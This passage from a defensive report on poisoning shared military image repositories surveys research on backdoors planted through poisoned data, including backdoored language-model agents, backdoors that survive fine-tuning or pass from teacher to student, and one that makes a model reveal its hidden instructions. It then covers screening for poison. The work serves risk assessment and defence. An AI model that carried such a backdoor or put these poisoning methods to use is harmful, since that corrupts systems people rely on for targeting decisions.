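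The number of poisoned samples also predicted success for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Here the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. The backdoor did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. In a related run, a backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the original on every standard benchmark the team tried.

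Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

For every harmful request with the trigger, that experiment's training data included one without it, paired with a refusal. Poison therefore always made up half of the harmful requests, however small its share of the whole dataset. This is good evidence that unrelated clean data does not dilute a backdoor. Adding a million pictures of tanks to the invented repository, for example, would probably do little to counter false labels on frigates. The experiment did not test the effect of adding many more clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones.

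Diluting the poisoned records with honest ones may fail partly because the honest records lack the trigger and so never contradict the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean data they are trained on.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single poisoned record can be enough to backdoor some simple models. In one of the earlier results it reviews, the number of poisoned records required depends on the number of input features and how often the attacker can accept failure, but not on the size of the training set.

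The figure of 250 poisoned documents has no direct equivalent for pictures. A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, and a language model learns from each token, while a labelled picture gives a classifier only one answer to learn. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. The team tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. The German backdoor slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. In the team's tests, backdoors planted in the first stage of training did not survive the later stage that turns a model into an assistant.

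Trade coverage has left out these limits. ExecutiveGov told defense readers that 250 documents could put a backdoor into a language model "of any size". It also repeated a claim that poisoning 3 percent of a training set lowers accuracy by 11 percent, but testers can't use that figure because ExecutiveGov didn't name the model, the task or the type of poison.

### Results from 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors can survive later training, at least in the models they tested. They trained three language models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 percent of the tokens poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor still made an agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

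Each agent had 32 attempts at every test prompt, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt produced the command. It succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts with the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9 percent with the 1.7-billion model and 13.1 percent with the 0.6-billion model. All three were trained on the same amount of poisoned data at the same rate, so neither the amount nor the rate explains the difference. The choice of trigger mattered as much as model size. The largest model's 92.7 percent was for trigger text that could occur naturally in a user's request. With a rare string that an attacker would have to plant, success on that model fell to 10.5 percent.

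The poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on general benchmarks and almost never produced the command without the trigger. The attack counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, which is a reasonable measure for an attacker with many chances. But a frigate trying to pass as a fishing boat may have to fool a recognizer in most frames of a video, which is harder.

Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens in these runs, roughly 240 times the number in the 250 documents. When they cut the rate to 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. A small amount of poison may therefore be enough for an attack to succeed occasionally, but a complicated behaviour that must work reliably after further training may need far more.

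Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8 percent of them "7". When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that share rose to 60.5 percent. The classifier almost never made this mistake on pictures without the patch.

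To illustrate their explanation, suppose every frigate in the training set has a painted symbol and the label "fishing boat". The label could then go with either the frigate's shape or the symbol. If *a* is the weight the model gives to the shape and *b* the weight it gives to the symbol, the poisoned pictures require only that *a* + *b* = 1, and the model may put most of the weight on the shape. Adding ordinary frigates with correct labels requires *a* = 0, which leaves *b* = 1, so the correctly labeled pictures make the model rely on the symbol.

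The same effect appeared in language models. In one test, Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The backdoor worked 58.7 percent of the time when 30 percent of the examples were poisoned, but never when all of them were. The team also found that the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a test on bird names, the backdoor worked 77.3 percent of the time with 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, but 7.7 percent of the time with 100 poisoned examples in a set of the same total size.

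The effect required clean data that resembled the poisoned data, and unrelated data alone did not produce it. A shared repository contains plenty of similar clean data, because its managers collect as many clean pictures of frigates as they can. A digit classifier is very different from a military recognizer, so the size of the effect in a military system is unknown. But a batch of suspicious pictures may still be harmful even if a model trained only on that batch shows nothing wrong.

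The percentage of poisoned examples can matter more than the number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave language models a hidden fondness for a chosen subject. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, both 40% of the data.

### General damage follows the rate

The amount of poisoned data needed is different when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. In that case, clean records counteract the poisoned ones because the model learns the right answers to the same questions from them.

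Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained on partly corrupted text with otherwise identical models trained on clean text. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean test data, and found that it roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoning rate. C and *a* varied with the model's size and the length of its training.

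The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poisoning rate ε falls. In the simplest theory, *a* should be 2. A small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and because a well-trained clean model is at a minimum of the error, the error rises with the square of that distance. Halving the rate would then cut the damage to a quarter.

The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens when rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. In a simplified model, they derived *a* from q, a number that describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. The value of *a* is q/(q + 2) when the number of examples is comparable to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q when examples far outnumber parameters.

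For q = 4, the two exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so cutting the poisoning rate to a hundredth would reduce the damage about 22-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second. These experiments do not test military recognizers, but if those behave the same way, general damage would fade slowly in programs with little data. Adding clean data helps in both cases, so a large repository offers some protection against this type of attack.

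### Detectors, satellites and radar

Many military recognition systems are object detectors, which both locate objects and classify them. Liezenga and colleagues expected that attacks on classifiers would not carry over directly to detectors, because an attacker can target either task. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) supports this with tests in which physical backdoors designed for classifiers had no effect on a detector, while one designed for detectors worked.

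The TNO team's experiment also shows why a count from one type of model can mislead a tester about another. At a poisoning rate of 40 percent, their best attack used at most about 580 images. That is nearly twice the 300 that gave a similar success rate among 3 million captioned pictures, where the poisoning rate was also much lower. Given the work by Clarke and colleagues, one possible reason is that so much poison left too few clean examples for the detector to single out the patch.

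Backdoors have worked much better on detectors trained with civilian pictures. *BadDet* (2022) demonstrated four attacks on two common detectors, and retraining on new data did not entirely remove them. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), researchers backdoored detectors using COCO and VOC, two public collections of everyday scenes. The detectors' scores on ordinary pictures did not obviously decline. When the trigger was present, one version of the attack made them miss most objects, and another pushed their score close to zero and made them take seven to ten times as long to process each picture. For a ship defending itself against incoming missiles, the delay might do as much harm as the errors.

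The evidence for overhead imagery comes from small public datasets. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a review of the field, describes the first backdoor experiments on satellite-image classifiers and illustrates one such attack with images from UC Merced, a collection sorted by land use. Later researchers used a dataset of Zurich to attack models that label each part of a satellite image. These datasets are far less varied than a military archive, and telling a harbour from a golf course is much easier than picking out a missile launcher under trees.

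Radar is harder still to judge. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) studies target recognition in synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes, but it tests crafted inputs to finished models rather than poisoned training data. It argues that armed forces guard their radar recordings and models closely, so experiments that give the attacker both may exaggerate the danger. An outsider would realistically have to simulate radar pictures of his own vehicles. So would a poisoner who cannot read the repository, but not an annotator or contractor who can browse it.

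None of the works discussed here measures how much poisoned data it would take to affect a radar recognizer, a sonar classifier or a small-drone detector. Such experiments may exist, and some may be classified, but for now a tester has no figure to start from.

Physical triggers add further uncertainty. The review of remote sensing mentions an experiment in which a sticker made a poisoned model read a stop sign as a speed limit of 100 km/h. A symbol painted on a ship lacks the advantages of a stop sign, which is flat, has a standard design and faces the camera at close range. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) lists what researchers would still need to measure for patches at sea, including the size and material of the patch, the position of the sun, the state of the sea and reflections from the water.

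### The sceptics

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) argue in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that laboratory results exaggerate the threat. They noted that companies worried about poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning, although researchers had never tested the methods under consistent or realistic conditions. When the team ran such tests, the results depended heavily on the experimental setup, and existing attacks sometimes failed in realistic settings. This matters for shared repositories because a poisoner usually can't choose which model a program trains or how the program trains it.

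Later work addresses much of this criticism for language models. Souly and colleagues varied the model, the amount of clean data, the order of the records and the speed of learning. The number of poisoned records remained the best predictor of the attack's success when those records were randomly mixed in. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model or its training, and still planted a backdoor that survived the whole training process. The criticism still applies to military detectors, because the TNO team's results varied so much with the dataset and the detector.

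The other sceptical study comes from RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from the Department of Defense's recognizers. They found many of them infeasible because the attacker would need to know too much and would have no practical way to deliver the attack. They also pointed to proven alternatives that do not attack the algorithm. Andrew Lohn, one of the researchers, warned about poisoned public datasets in his work for CSET, so a researcher can take poisoning seriously and still doubt that many battlefield attacks on AI are feasible.

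RAND's argument applies only partly to poisoning, because Zhang and colleagues introduce the problem as one of specially crafted inputs that fool a trained algorithm. But someone planting a backdoor also needs a good deal of knowledge, such as which pictures a program will select and how its sensors will see the trigger, and must then get the trigger onto the right ship on the right day. If a smoke screen or a tarpaulin would hide the ship just as well, spending years poisoning a repository makes little sense.

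But delivery may be easier for a poisoner. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) accepts that academic attacks may fail in the real world, but notes that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical once the attacker has access. The twelve engineers who can overwrite labels in the invented repository already have that access. An attacker who only wants a recognizer to misjudge one class of missile boat could also do without a trigger, avoiding the hardest part of the operation in the field.

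Hershkovitz takes the opposite view from RAND, calling poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". That is fair for open web data, but it overstates the experimental evidence for military recognizers. The experiment closest to that case produced an unreliable backdoor that ordinary testing would probably have exposed.

### Using the numbers

This evidence does not establish a safe amount of poisoned data, but it does show that less than 1 percent can be harmful. A cautious working assumption is that a few hundred coordinated records in a program's training set might be enough to plant a backdoor, and far fewer to corrupt a rare class.

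If an annotator in the hypothetical repository falsifies 300 labels, the colleagues who relabel one picture in ten will see about 30 of them, and the chance they see none is negligible (0.9³⁰⁰). The check is therefore useful against a backdoor that needs hundreds of false labels, provided someone looks for a pattern in the disagreements. It is weak against an annotator who needs only ten false labels to corrupt the class for a rare type of boat, and it does nothing about the import account.

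| Finding | Main evidence | Can a tester apply it to a military recognizer? |
|---|---|---|
| A rate far below 1 percent can be enough for a backdoor | Captioned pictures (Carlini and Terzis) and language models (Souly and colleagues) | Yes, as a warning. A low rate is no proof of safety. |
| About 250 poisoned documents are enough | Language models of up to 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | No. Documents and pictures are not comparable units. |
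| Unrelated clean data does not dilute a backdoor | Fine-tuned language models (Souly and colleagues) | Probably, but it needs a test on military imagery. |
| Similar clean data can strengthen a backdoor | A digit classifier and small language models (Clarke and colleagues) | Possibly. Test suspicious records together with clean ones. |
| Larger models are easier to backdoor | Captioned pictures (Carlini and Terzis) and language-model agents (Hu and colleagues) | Uncertain. Small onboard models may resist better, but false labels act on them directly. |
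| General damage grows with the poisoning rate | Language models (Halder and colleagues) | The direction probably applies, but the exponents do not. |
| Clean accuracy hardly changes | Most of the large experiments | Only for a competent attack. The one on military vehicles did visible damage (Liezenga and colleagues). |
| A given attack succeeds on a classifier | Public image datasets | No, if the recognizer is a detector. |
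| Physical triggers work | Road signs and everyday scenes | Not without trials at realistic ranges, angles and weather. |
| Amount of poison needed for radar, sonar or drone detection | None in the works discussed here | There is no figure to apply. The program has to run its own experiment. |

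## How one compromised repository reaches many models

Poison in a shared repository can reach a model by four routes. Several programs may train on the same records, or they may reuse the repository's labels with their own copies of the pictures. They may adapt a base model that someone else trained on the repository's data. A model trained on poisoned data may also label pictures for another model. Download logs usually show which programs took pictures, but they may not list one that only received a finished model from a contractor.

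### The same records in several training sets

Suppose an attacker plants 500 poisoned records in the hypothetical repository, all with the same trigger and false label. Programs A to E draw their images at random, so the number of poisoned records each program receives is roughly proportional to how much of the repository it draws.

| Invented program | Images drawn | Poisoned records, on average | Poisoning rate | Exposed if about 100 records are needed? |
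|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600,000 | 300 | 0.05% | Yes |
| B | 400,000 | 200 | 0.05% | Yes |
| C | 250,000 | 125 | 0.05% | Yes |
| D | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% | No |
| E | 50,000 | 25 | 0.05% | No |

Every program has the same expected poisoning rate because a random draw is equally likely to pick any record, poisoned or clean. If a backdoor needs about 100 poisoned records whatever the size of the training set, as the evidence on language models suggests, only A, B and C are exposed. If only the rate matters, all five are equally exposed.

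The actual numbers will vary a little around these averages. Program C has about a 0.4 percent chance of drawing fewer than 100 poisoned records, and D has almost no chance of drawing 100 or more. The attacker would have to plant 1,000 records for D to draw an average of 100, and 2,000 for E to draw that many.

The models can learn the same backdoor from different records. On average, only 30 of the 500 end up in all three training sets of A, B and C (500 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25), but all 500 encode the same rule. An investigator who looked only at records that the three programs have in common would miss most of the poison. About 77 of the 500 reach none of the five programs and stay in the repository, where a later program could use them.

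Real programs seldom select records at random. If all 500 poisoned records are among the 100,000 ship images, a program that takes only ship images trains on data that is 0.5 percent poisoned, ten times the rate for the whole repository. Even if it takes a fifth of the ship images, it gets about 100 poisoned ones.

An attacker may be able to exploit the way programs choose training images. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) considers a supplier who can see only the data for one class and leaves every label correct. The supplier adds the trigger to images that are hard for a model to classify, which makes the backdoor more effective than adding it to random images. Developers sometimes favour hard images too, because a model learns little from easy ones. A program that selects hard images from a shared repository might therefore end up with a higher proportion of poisoned images than the repository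 as a whole.

The number of models at risk can also grow long after the attack. Herpig (2020) points out in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* that people who store data may not know whether anyone will train a model on it. His example is a photograph that a user posts for friends and a third party later collects for a facial recognition system. Similarly, a squadron might keep its recordings for intelligence reports, with controls that suit that purpose, and a program might train a model on them five years later.

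### Reused labels

Labels can spread without the pictures. A program might buy its own satellite pictures and download only the repository's labels for them, to save its annotators work. The hashes of its pictures would match those of the supplier's originals, but the labels could still be false.

An attack called FLIP, from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), plants a backdoor by changing only the labels. The attacker first trains models on a private, poisoned copy of the data, in which some pictures contain the trigger, and records how the models' parameters change. The attacker then searches for false labels that would make a model's parameters change in the same way when it trains on the original pictures. The victim's model learns to respond to the trigger even though none of its training pictures contain it.

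Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. They changed 1,500 labels, or 3 percent, and used a faint wave pattern across the whole picture as the trigger. The resulting model classified 99.7 percent of trucks with the trigger as deer, and its accuracy on pictures without the trigger fell by about three points. With a small patch in the corner as the trigger, the attack succeeded 32.4 percent of the time, although FLIP's inventors had reported 99.9 percent.

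Three percent of the invented repository's labels would be 30,000. No single annotator can set that many, but the twelve people who can change labels through the import account easily could. The attack is less certain to spread to all five programs. The attacker picks labels that work together on a whole training set, and program C would receive only about a quarter of them. Dey and Islam trained their models on the complete set, so their results don't show how well the attack would work on a random sample.

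Relabelling should defeat this attack, because the pictures are unaltered and a new annotator would see a truck. It would not help against altered pictures with correct labels, like the poisoned frogs. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), for example, the attacker makes such pictures hard to classify without the trigger, so the model learns to rely on the trigger.

Filtering also only partly works. Dey and Islam used a separate public image model, which had never seen the labels, to find pictures that didn't resemble the rest of their labelled class. Deleting those pictures and retraining the classifier removed the truck-to-deer backdoor, but about a quarter of the attack survived on three harder pairs of classes: dogs labelled as cats, cats as dogs, and cars as trucks. A missile boat probably resembles a patrol boat at least as closely as a car resembles a truck, so a program that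 filters its own copy of the repository may remove only some of the poison.

### Base models adapted many times

Poisoned data only has to corrupt a base model once, because every program that adapts the model receives a copy of what the model learned. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) demonstrated this with image encoders. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, which a developer can then use to train a small classifier with relatively few labelled pictures.

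The attacker chooses a trigger and a reference picture, such as a photograph of a truck. Suppose the altered encoder is f, the classifier that a developer builds on it is g, the reference picture is r, and x + t is any picture x with the trigger t added. Jia and colleagues adjusted f until

f(x + t) ≈ f(r), and therefore g(f(x + t)) ≈ g(f(r)).

If the classifier labels the reference picture "truck", it will also label almost any picture containing the trigger as "truck". The team also kept the encoder's output for ordinary pictures nearly unchanged, so the classifiers stayed accurate. The attacker doesn't need to see the developer's training data.

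In one test, a single altered encoder carried backdoors into three classifiers. When pictures contained the trigger, the attack succeeded on 93 percent of traffic signs and on 100 percent of both house numbers and a set of everyday objects and animals. In most of the experiments, accuracy on pictures without the trigger changed by less than one percentage point. The method also worked on encoders released by Google and OpenAI, with success rates of about 99 percent or more.

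The attack fails if the developer's classifier gets the reference picture wrong. Three photographs of trucks, each used alone, gave success rates of 99.7, 11.6 and 0.2 percent. Using all three together gave 99.2 percent, so an attacker who doesn't know what the developer will build can compensate with a few extra pictures.

This experiment shows how well a backdoor can spread from a base model, but it does not show that poisoned data can create the backdoor. Jia and colleagues changed the encoder's parameters directly, which would require access to the model file. The developers in their tests also trained only the small classifier, while many programs would adjust the whole model, including the encoder.

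Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, later got similar results by poisoning only the unlabeled training data. Many encoders learn by taking two random crops of a picture and treating them as alike. Liu and colleagues joined a picture they wanted misclassified to one from the class they wanted it mistaken for, side by side or one above the other. When one crop fell on the first picture and the other on the second, the encoder learned to treat the two pictures as alike.

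This attack needs no trigger, but it affects only the pictures the attacker chose in advance. With a poisoning rate of 1 percent for each task, it succeeded 80 percent of the time on everyday objects, 90 percent on face masks and 50 percent on satellite pictures of land, all through the same encoder. Dividing a total of 1 percent among the three tasks made the attack less successful. An attacker therefore needs more poison to reach several unrelated programs through one base model than to reach several ship recognizers.

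One percent of the hypothetical repository is 10,000 pictures, and only a large supplier or someone with a privileged account could insert that many. Liu and colleagues also found that pictures of ships and airplanes were harder to attack than pictures of deer, birds or dogs. But their pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, so this finding should reassure a navy only slightly.

### Fine-tuning a poisoned base model

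Most programs would fine-tune a base model on their own data, and many developers hope that clean data will remove the effects of any earlier poisoning. Fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that representative backdoors in language models lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning.

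A backdoor that partly survives fine-tuning may still be useful to an attacker. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made a language model reveal its hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 percent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 percent for one fine-tuned from a clean base, a difference too small for an ordinary acceptance test to detect.

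Backdoors are much more likely to survive fine-tuning if the attacker plans for it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The researchers found the parts of a base model that fine-tuning hardly changes and put the backdoor there. After users fine-tuned the model on clean data, the backdoor succeeded 95 and 92 percent of the time in two simulators and 80 percent of the time on real-world robot tasks. An earlier method succeeded only 32 to 39 percent of the time. The attacker has to edit the model itself, so the result applies more to a dishonest vendor than to someone who can only write to the repository.

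A backdoor can also survive later training on clean data if the original dose of poison was large. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), attack success stayed above 90 percent after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, but poison had made up 25 to 50 percent of the original training data. Few contributors to a shared repository could supply that much of a model's training data. The result from Hu and colleagues is more worrying because their agents kept a backdoor after training on data that was only 0.1 percent poison.

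Programs that start from the same poisoned model may also end up with different remnants of the backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on one 8-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned a second, known backdoor into a model that already had an unknown one, hoping to overwrite the first. This erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors. Others survived in full or in part, and in some cases the old trigger set off the new behaviour. Further training to remove the known backdoor cleared almost all the survivors. So if program A tests its adapted model and finds no backdoor, program B cannot assume that its own model is clean.

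Testing only the base model is also risky because some backdoors stay dormant until a developer fine-tunes the model, as *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes. Inspecting the published training data may not help either, because, as Lohn notes, a supplier could train a model on malicious data and release a clean dataset with it.

### From one model to another

A teacher is a model that labels data for another model, called the student, to learn from. How much poison passes from teacher to student depends on what the student receives. It may receive only the teacher's final answer, such as "patrol boat", or the full list of probabilities, such as 70 percent patrol boat, 25 percent missile boat and 5 percent ferry. Developers often prefer the full list because it contains more information.

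In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) trained student language models to copy the probabilities of six backdoored teachers on clean instructions. The backdoors mostly failed to transfer, and none worked more than 6 percent of the time in a student. The triggers were words that rarely occur in ordinary instructions, so the students had almost no chance to learn how their teachers responded to them.

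The team then built triggers from several words that are common individually but rarely appear together. Each word shifted the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the harmful answer, and the students learned from these shifts. The backdoor now worked in up to about 60 percent of attempts, although the teachers' written answers would have looked normal.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of teaching. The teacher models refused at least 99 percent of requests that contained the trigger. Student models that learned from the teachers' written output refused between 0 and 3 percent, about the same as models with no backdoor. Student models that copied the teachers' probabilities on ordinary requests refused between 19 and 85.5 percent.

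If pictures behave like text in this respect, a backdoor set off by a painted symbol would probably not spread from the invented repository's labelling model to other models unless the symbol appeared in the new pictures, because the labelling model stores only a label. That would change if the managers also stored probabilities. A simple error, such as calling a missile boat a patrol boat, needs no trigger, so every program that uses the model's labels could learn it.

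General tendencies may pass between language models even through output that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes student models that picked up a teacher model's strong preference for cats from lists of numbers. But the paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, so it may not apply to models trained in other ways.

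Replacing a suspect labelling model with a clean one does not solve the problem if the pictures are poisoned. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the attacker adds a trigger to pictures and alters them so that a clean labelling model, the teacher, mislabels them. The student model trained on the teacher's output then learns to connect the trigger with the wrong label. The attack worked at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, which is high for a large repository but conceivable for a single delivery of new pictures.

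### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components meant to back each other up, as when two fire pumps share a power line and the line fails. Software has the same problem. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in a free encryption tool that a handful of volunteers maintained. When its discoverers announced it in 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable.

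Suppose that each of five models has a 2 percent chance of being compromised. If the chances are independent, because each model has its own data and its own suppliers, the chance that all five are compromised is

0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032,

or about 3 in a billion. Now suppose that all five depend on one repository, which has a 2 percent chance of compromise, and that any poison in it takes hold in every model. The chance that all five are compromised is then 2 percent, about six million times higher.

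| | Five independent sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for each model | 2% | 2% |
| Expected number of compromised models | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is compromised | 9.6% | 2% |
| Chance that all five are compromised | About 3 in a billion | 2% |

Sharing a repository leaves the expected number of compromised models unchanged. It makes a compromise less likely, but any compromise affects every model. A program office that assesses only its own model will not notice the difference, because that model's chance of being compromised is 2 percent with or without sharing.

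The difference matters most when forces use one model to check another. Suppose a patrol aircraft and a warship each have a recognizer, and the crew fires only if both classify a contact as hostile. The chance that both recognizers are compromised is 0.04 percent (0.02²) if their sources are independent. If they share a source, it is 2 percent, fifty times as high, and the same painted symbol might hide a frigate from both.

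### Varied models and sensors

One objection to this calculation is that the poison will not work on every model. Programs use different model designs, sensors and training methods, and the TNO team's attack on military vehicles worked much better on one detector than on another.

Variety among models mainly reduces the chance that all of them are compromised. Suppose the repository has a 2 percent chance of being poisoned, and the poison has a 50 percent chance of taking hold in each of five models, independently of the others. The chance that all five are compromised falls from 2 percent to about 0.06 percent (0.02 × 0.5⁵), or 1 in 1,600, but the chance that at least one is compromised hardly changes, at 1.94 percent. Assuming independence probably overstates the benefit, because programs that use similar designs tend to be vulnerable to the same poison.

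Experiments suggest that using a different architecture gives a model only weak protection on its own. Liu and colleagues trained three encoder designs on each of two poisoned datasets, and the attack succeeded between 70 and 90 percent of the time in all six cases. According to Dey and Islam, the original work on FLIP also showed that the attacker does not have to use the same architecture as the victim. A very small model may be an exception, since one tested by Carlini and Terzis never acquired a backdoor.

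Augmentation is similarly unreliable as a defence. Developers routinely crop, flip or recolour training pictures at random to add variety, and cropping may cut out a trigger in the corner. But the attack by Liu and colleagues depends on random cropping. Their defences, including training without cropping, reduced the attack's success but generally made the encoder less useful.

Using different types of sensor offers better protection. A radar recognizer does not train on camera images, and a symbol painted on a ship is unlikely to show up in a radar image. If a weapon requires its camera and radar recognizers to agree, an attacker who has poisoned only the camera images will probably fail.

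The labels may still connect the two. Radar pictures are hard for people to read, so annotators may identify a ship from a camera picture taken at the same moment and copy the label to the radar picture. If the camera picture shows a barge disguised as a frigate, the false label enters both training sets. None of the works discussed here tests whether poison spreads between sensors this way, but a tester can easily ask how the radar pictures got their labels.

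### Central and scattered stores

A central repository is easier to protect than five separate ones. Its managers can hire security staff, keep signed logs and get second opinions on images of rare ships, while a small program may keep its pictures in an unmonitored folder. Lohn argues that engineers have time to examine only the most critical resources, and suggests scoring each one by how confident researchers are in its security. A false label found in a central repository needs correcting only once, and investigators can start from one place when they trace the affected models.

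Whether this outweighs the danger of common-cause failure depends on how much worse it is to lose five models together than one at a time. Take the harm from one compromised model as 1, and suppose that losing all five together causes harm M. Five separate stores, each with a 2 percent chance of compromise, give an expected harm of about 0.1, ignoring the rare cases in which several fail at once. A central store with a chance p of compromise gives an expected harm of pM. It is therefore the better choice if

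p < 0.1 / M.

If the harm simply adds up, losing all five recognizers is five times as bad as losing one (M = 5), and the central store only has to be slightly safer than the separate ones, with a chance of compromise below 2 percent. If losing all five is 50 times as bad, because no sound recognizer is left, the chance has to be below 0.2 percent. Managers would then have to make the central store ten times safer than each separate one, even though its value would attract more determined attackers. No published figures show whether defense repositories achieve this.

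Separate stores may also share suppliers. Five programs with their own folders may still buy labels from the same firm and pictures from the same satellite company, and start from the same public base model. If one of these suppliers has a 2 percent chance of being compromised, and its poisoned material corrupts every model, all five models still have a 2 percent chance of failing together, in addition to the risks from five poorly guarded folders. Before counting separate stores as protection, a tester should trace each one back to its suppliers and identify any they share.

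A sensible compromise is to keep the central repository but train at least one backup model on data that never passed through it. In the invented example, program E could replace its 50,000 shared images with pictures from other aircraft, labelled by a different firm. At 30 seconds a picture, the labelling would take about 420 hours, a small amount of work for a weapon program. E's recognizer would also need a different base model, because a shared one could still pass on the same backdoor.

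This works for common ships, but if only twenty pictures of a rare missile boat exist, the programs will have to share them and check each one against the original recording.

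## Screening the data and the models for poison

Programs that share a repository can share the work of screening it. Provenance checks show whether someone changed a record, while screening looks for signs of poison in the pictures, the labels and the finished models. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, because they remove ordinary errors that would otherwise waste time in the slower ones.

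### Duplicates and damaged files

A computer can check a million pictures for duplicates overnight. Exact copies have the same hash. To find near-copies, software reduces each picture to a short fingerprint that changes little when someone crops or re-encodes the file, then looks for similar fingerprints. In the invented repository, the managers would catch a squadron that uploads a slightly altered picture so that the cleaning job deletes the original, but only if they ran the comparison before the cleaning job. Software can also find files whose size or compression doesn't match the camera that supposedly took them.

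The Department of Defense has tools for much of this work. Its AI office, CDAO, set up the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) to develop common testing software. Programs had been building their own tools, with few guarantees that these were mature or worked together, according to *CDAO JATIC*, a page by Kitware, one of the contractors. CDAO still listed JATIC among its testing resources in July 2026.

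JATIC's main tool for datasets is DataEval, which focuses on computer vision. According to its guide for test engineers, DataEval has functions that find duplicates, outliers, loading errors and annotation errors, and that count labels. The documentation does not present DataEval as a poison detector. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* divides DataEval's functions into bias, feasibility, cleaning and shift, and does not mention poisoning under any of them.

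The bias tools could still help, because they look for correlations that may lead a model to learn a shortcut, and a trigger is a shortcut of this kind. They might find a trigger if all the poisoned pictures came from the same aircraft or the same week, but probably not if the pictures had only a painted symbol in common and nobody had recorded the symbol. The published descriptions give no detection rate for poisoned data, so a program would have to measure one itself. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) also lists IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox among the JATIC tools. This library of attacks and defenses is closer to what a tester needs here.

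### Second labels and second sources

Checking labels takes more work because people have to do it. At 30 seconds a picture, a second team would need about 830 hours to relabel all 100,000 ship pictures in the invented repository without seeing the original labels. Relabelling only a sample would take less time.

The existing check of one picture in ten would include about 30 of an annotator's 300 false labels, but honest annotators also disagree. If they disagree on 2 percent of pictures, a second team that rechecks 2,000 labels should disagree with about 40 of them, give or take 6. Another 30 disagreements from the false labels would be far more than chance would explain. The second team also needs its own instructions, in case someone has altered the first team's.

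CDAO's slides suggest using a model's test results to find possible labeling errors. A person then checks only the pictures where the model's output differs from the label. This works for scattered mistakes, but the model should be trained on data from outside the repository so that it doesn't repeat the repository's false labels.

More annotators will not help if the picture is misleading, as with a barge disguised as a frigate. The tester needs a second source, such as a radar track, a port record or the ship's radio identification. Each comparison may take several minutes and require another office's records, so it is best kept for rare ships and pictures that other checks have flagged. The radio signal is the weakest of these sources because a navy that stages a scene can also transmit a false identity.

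### Patterns in the learned features

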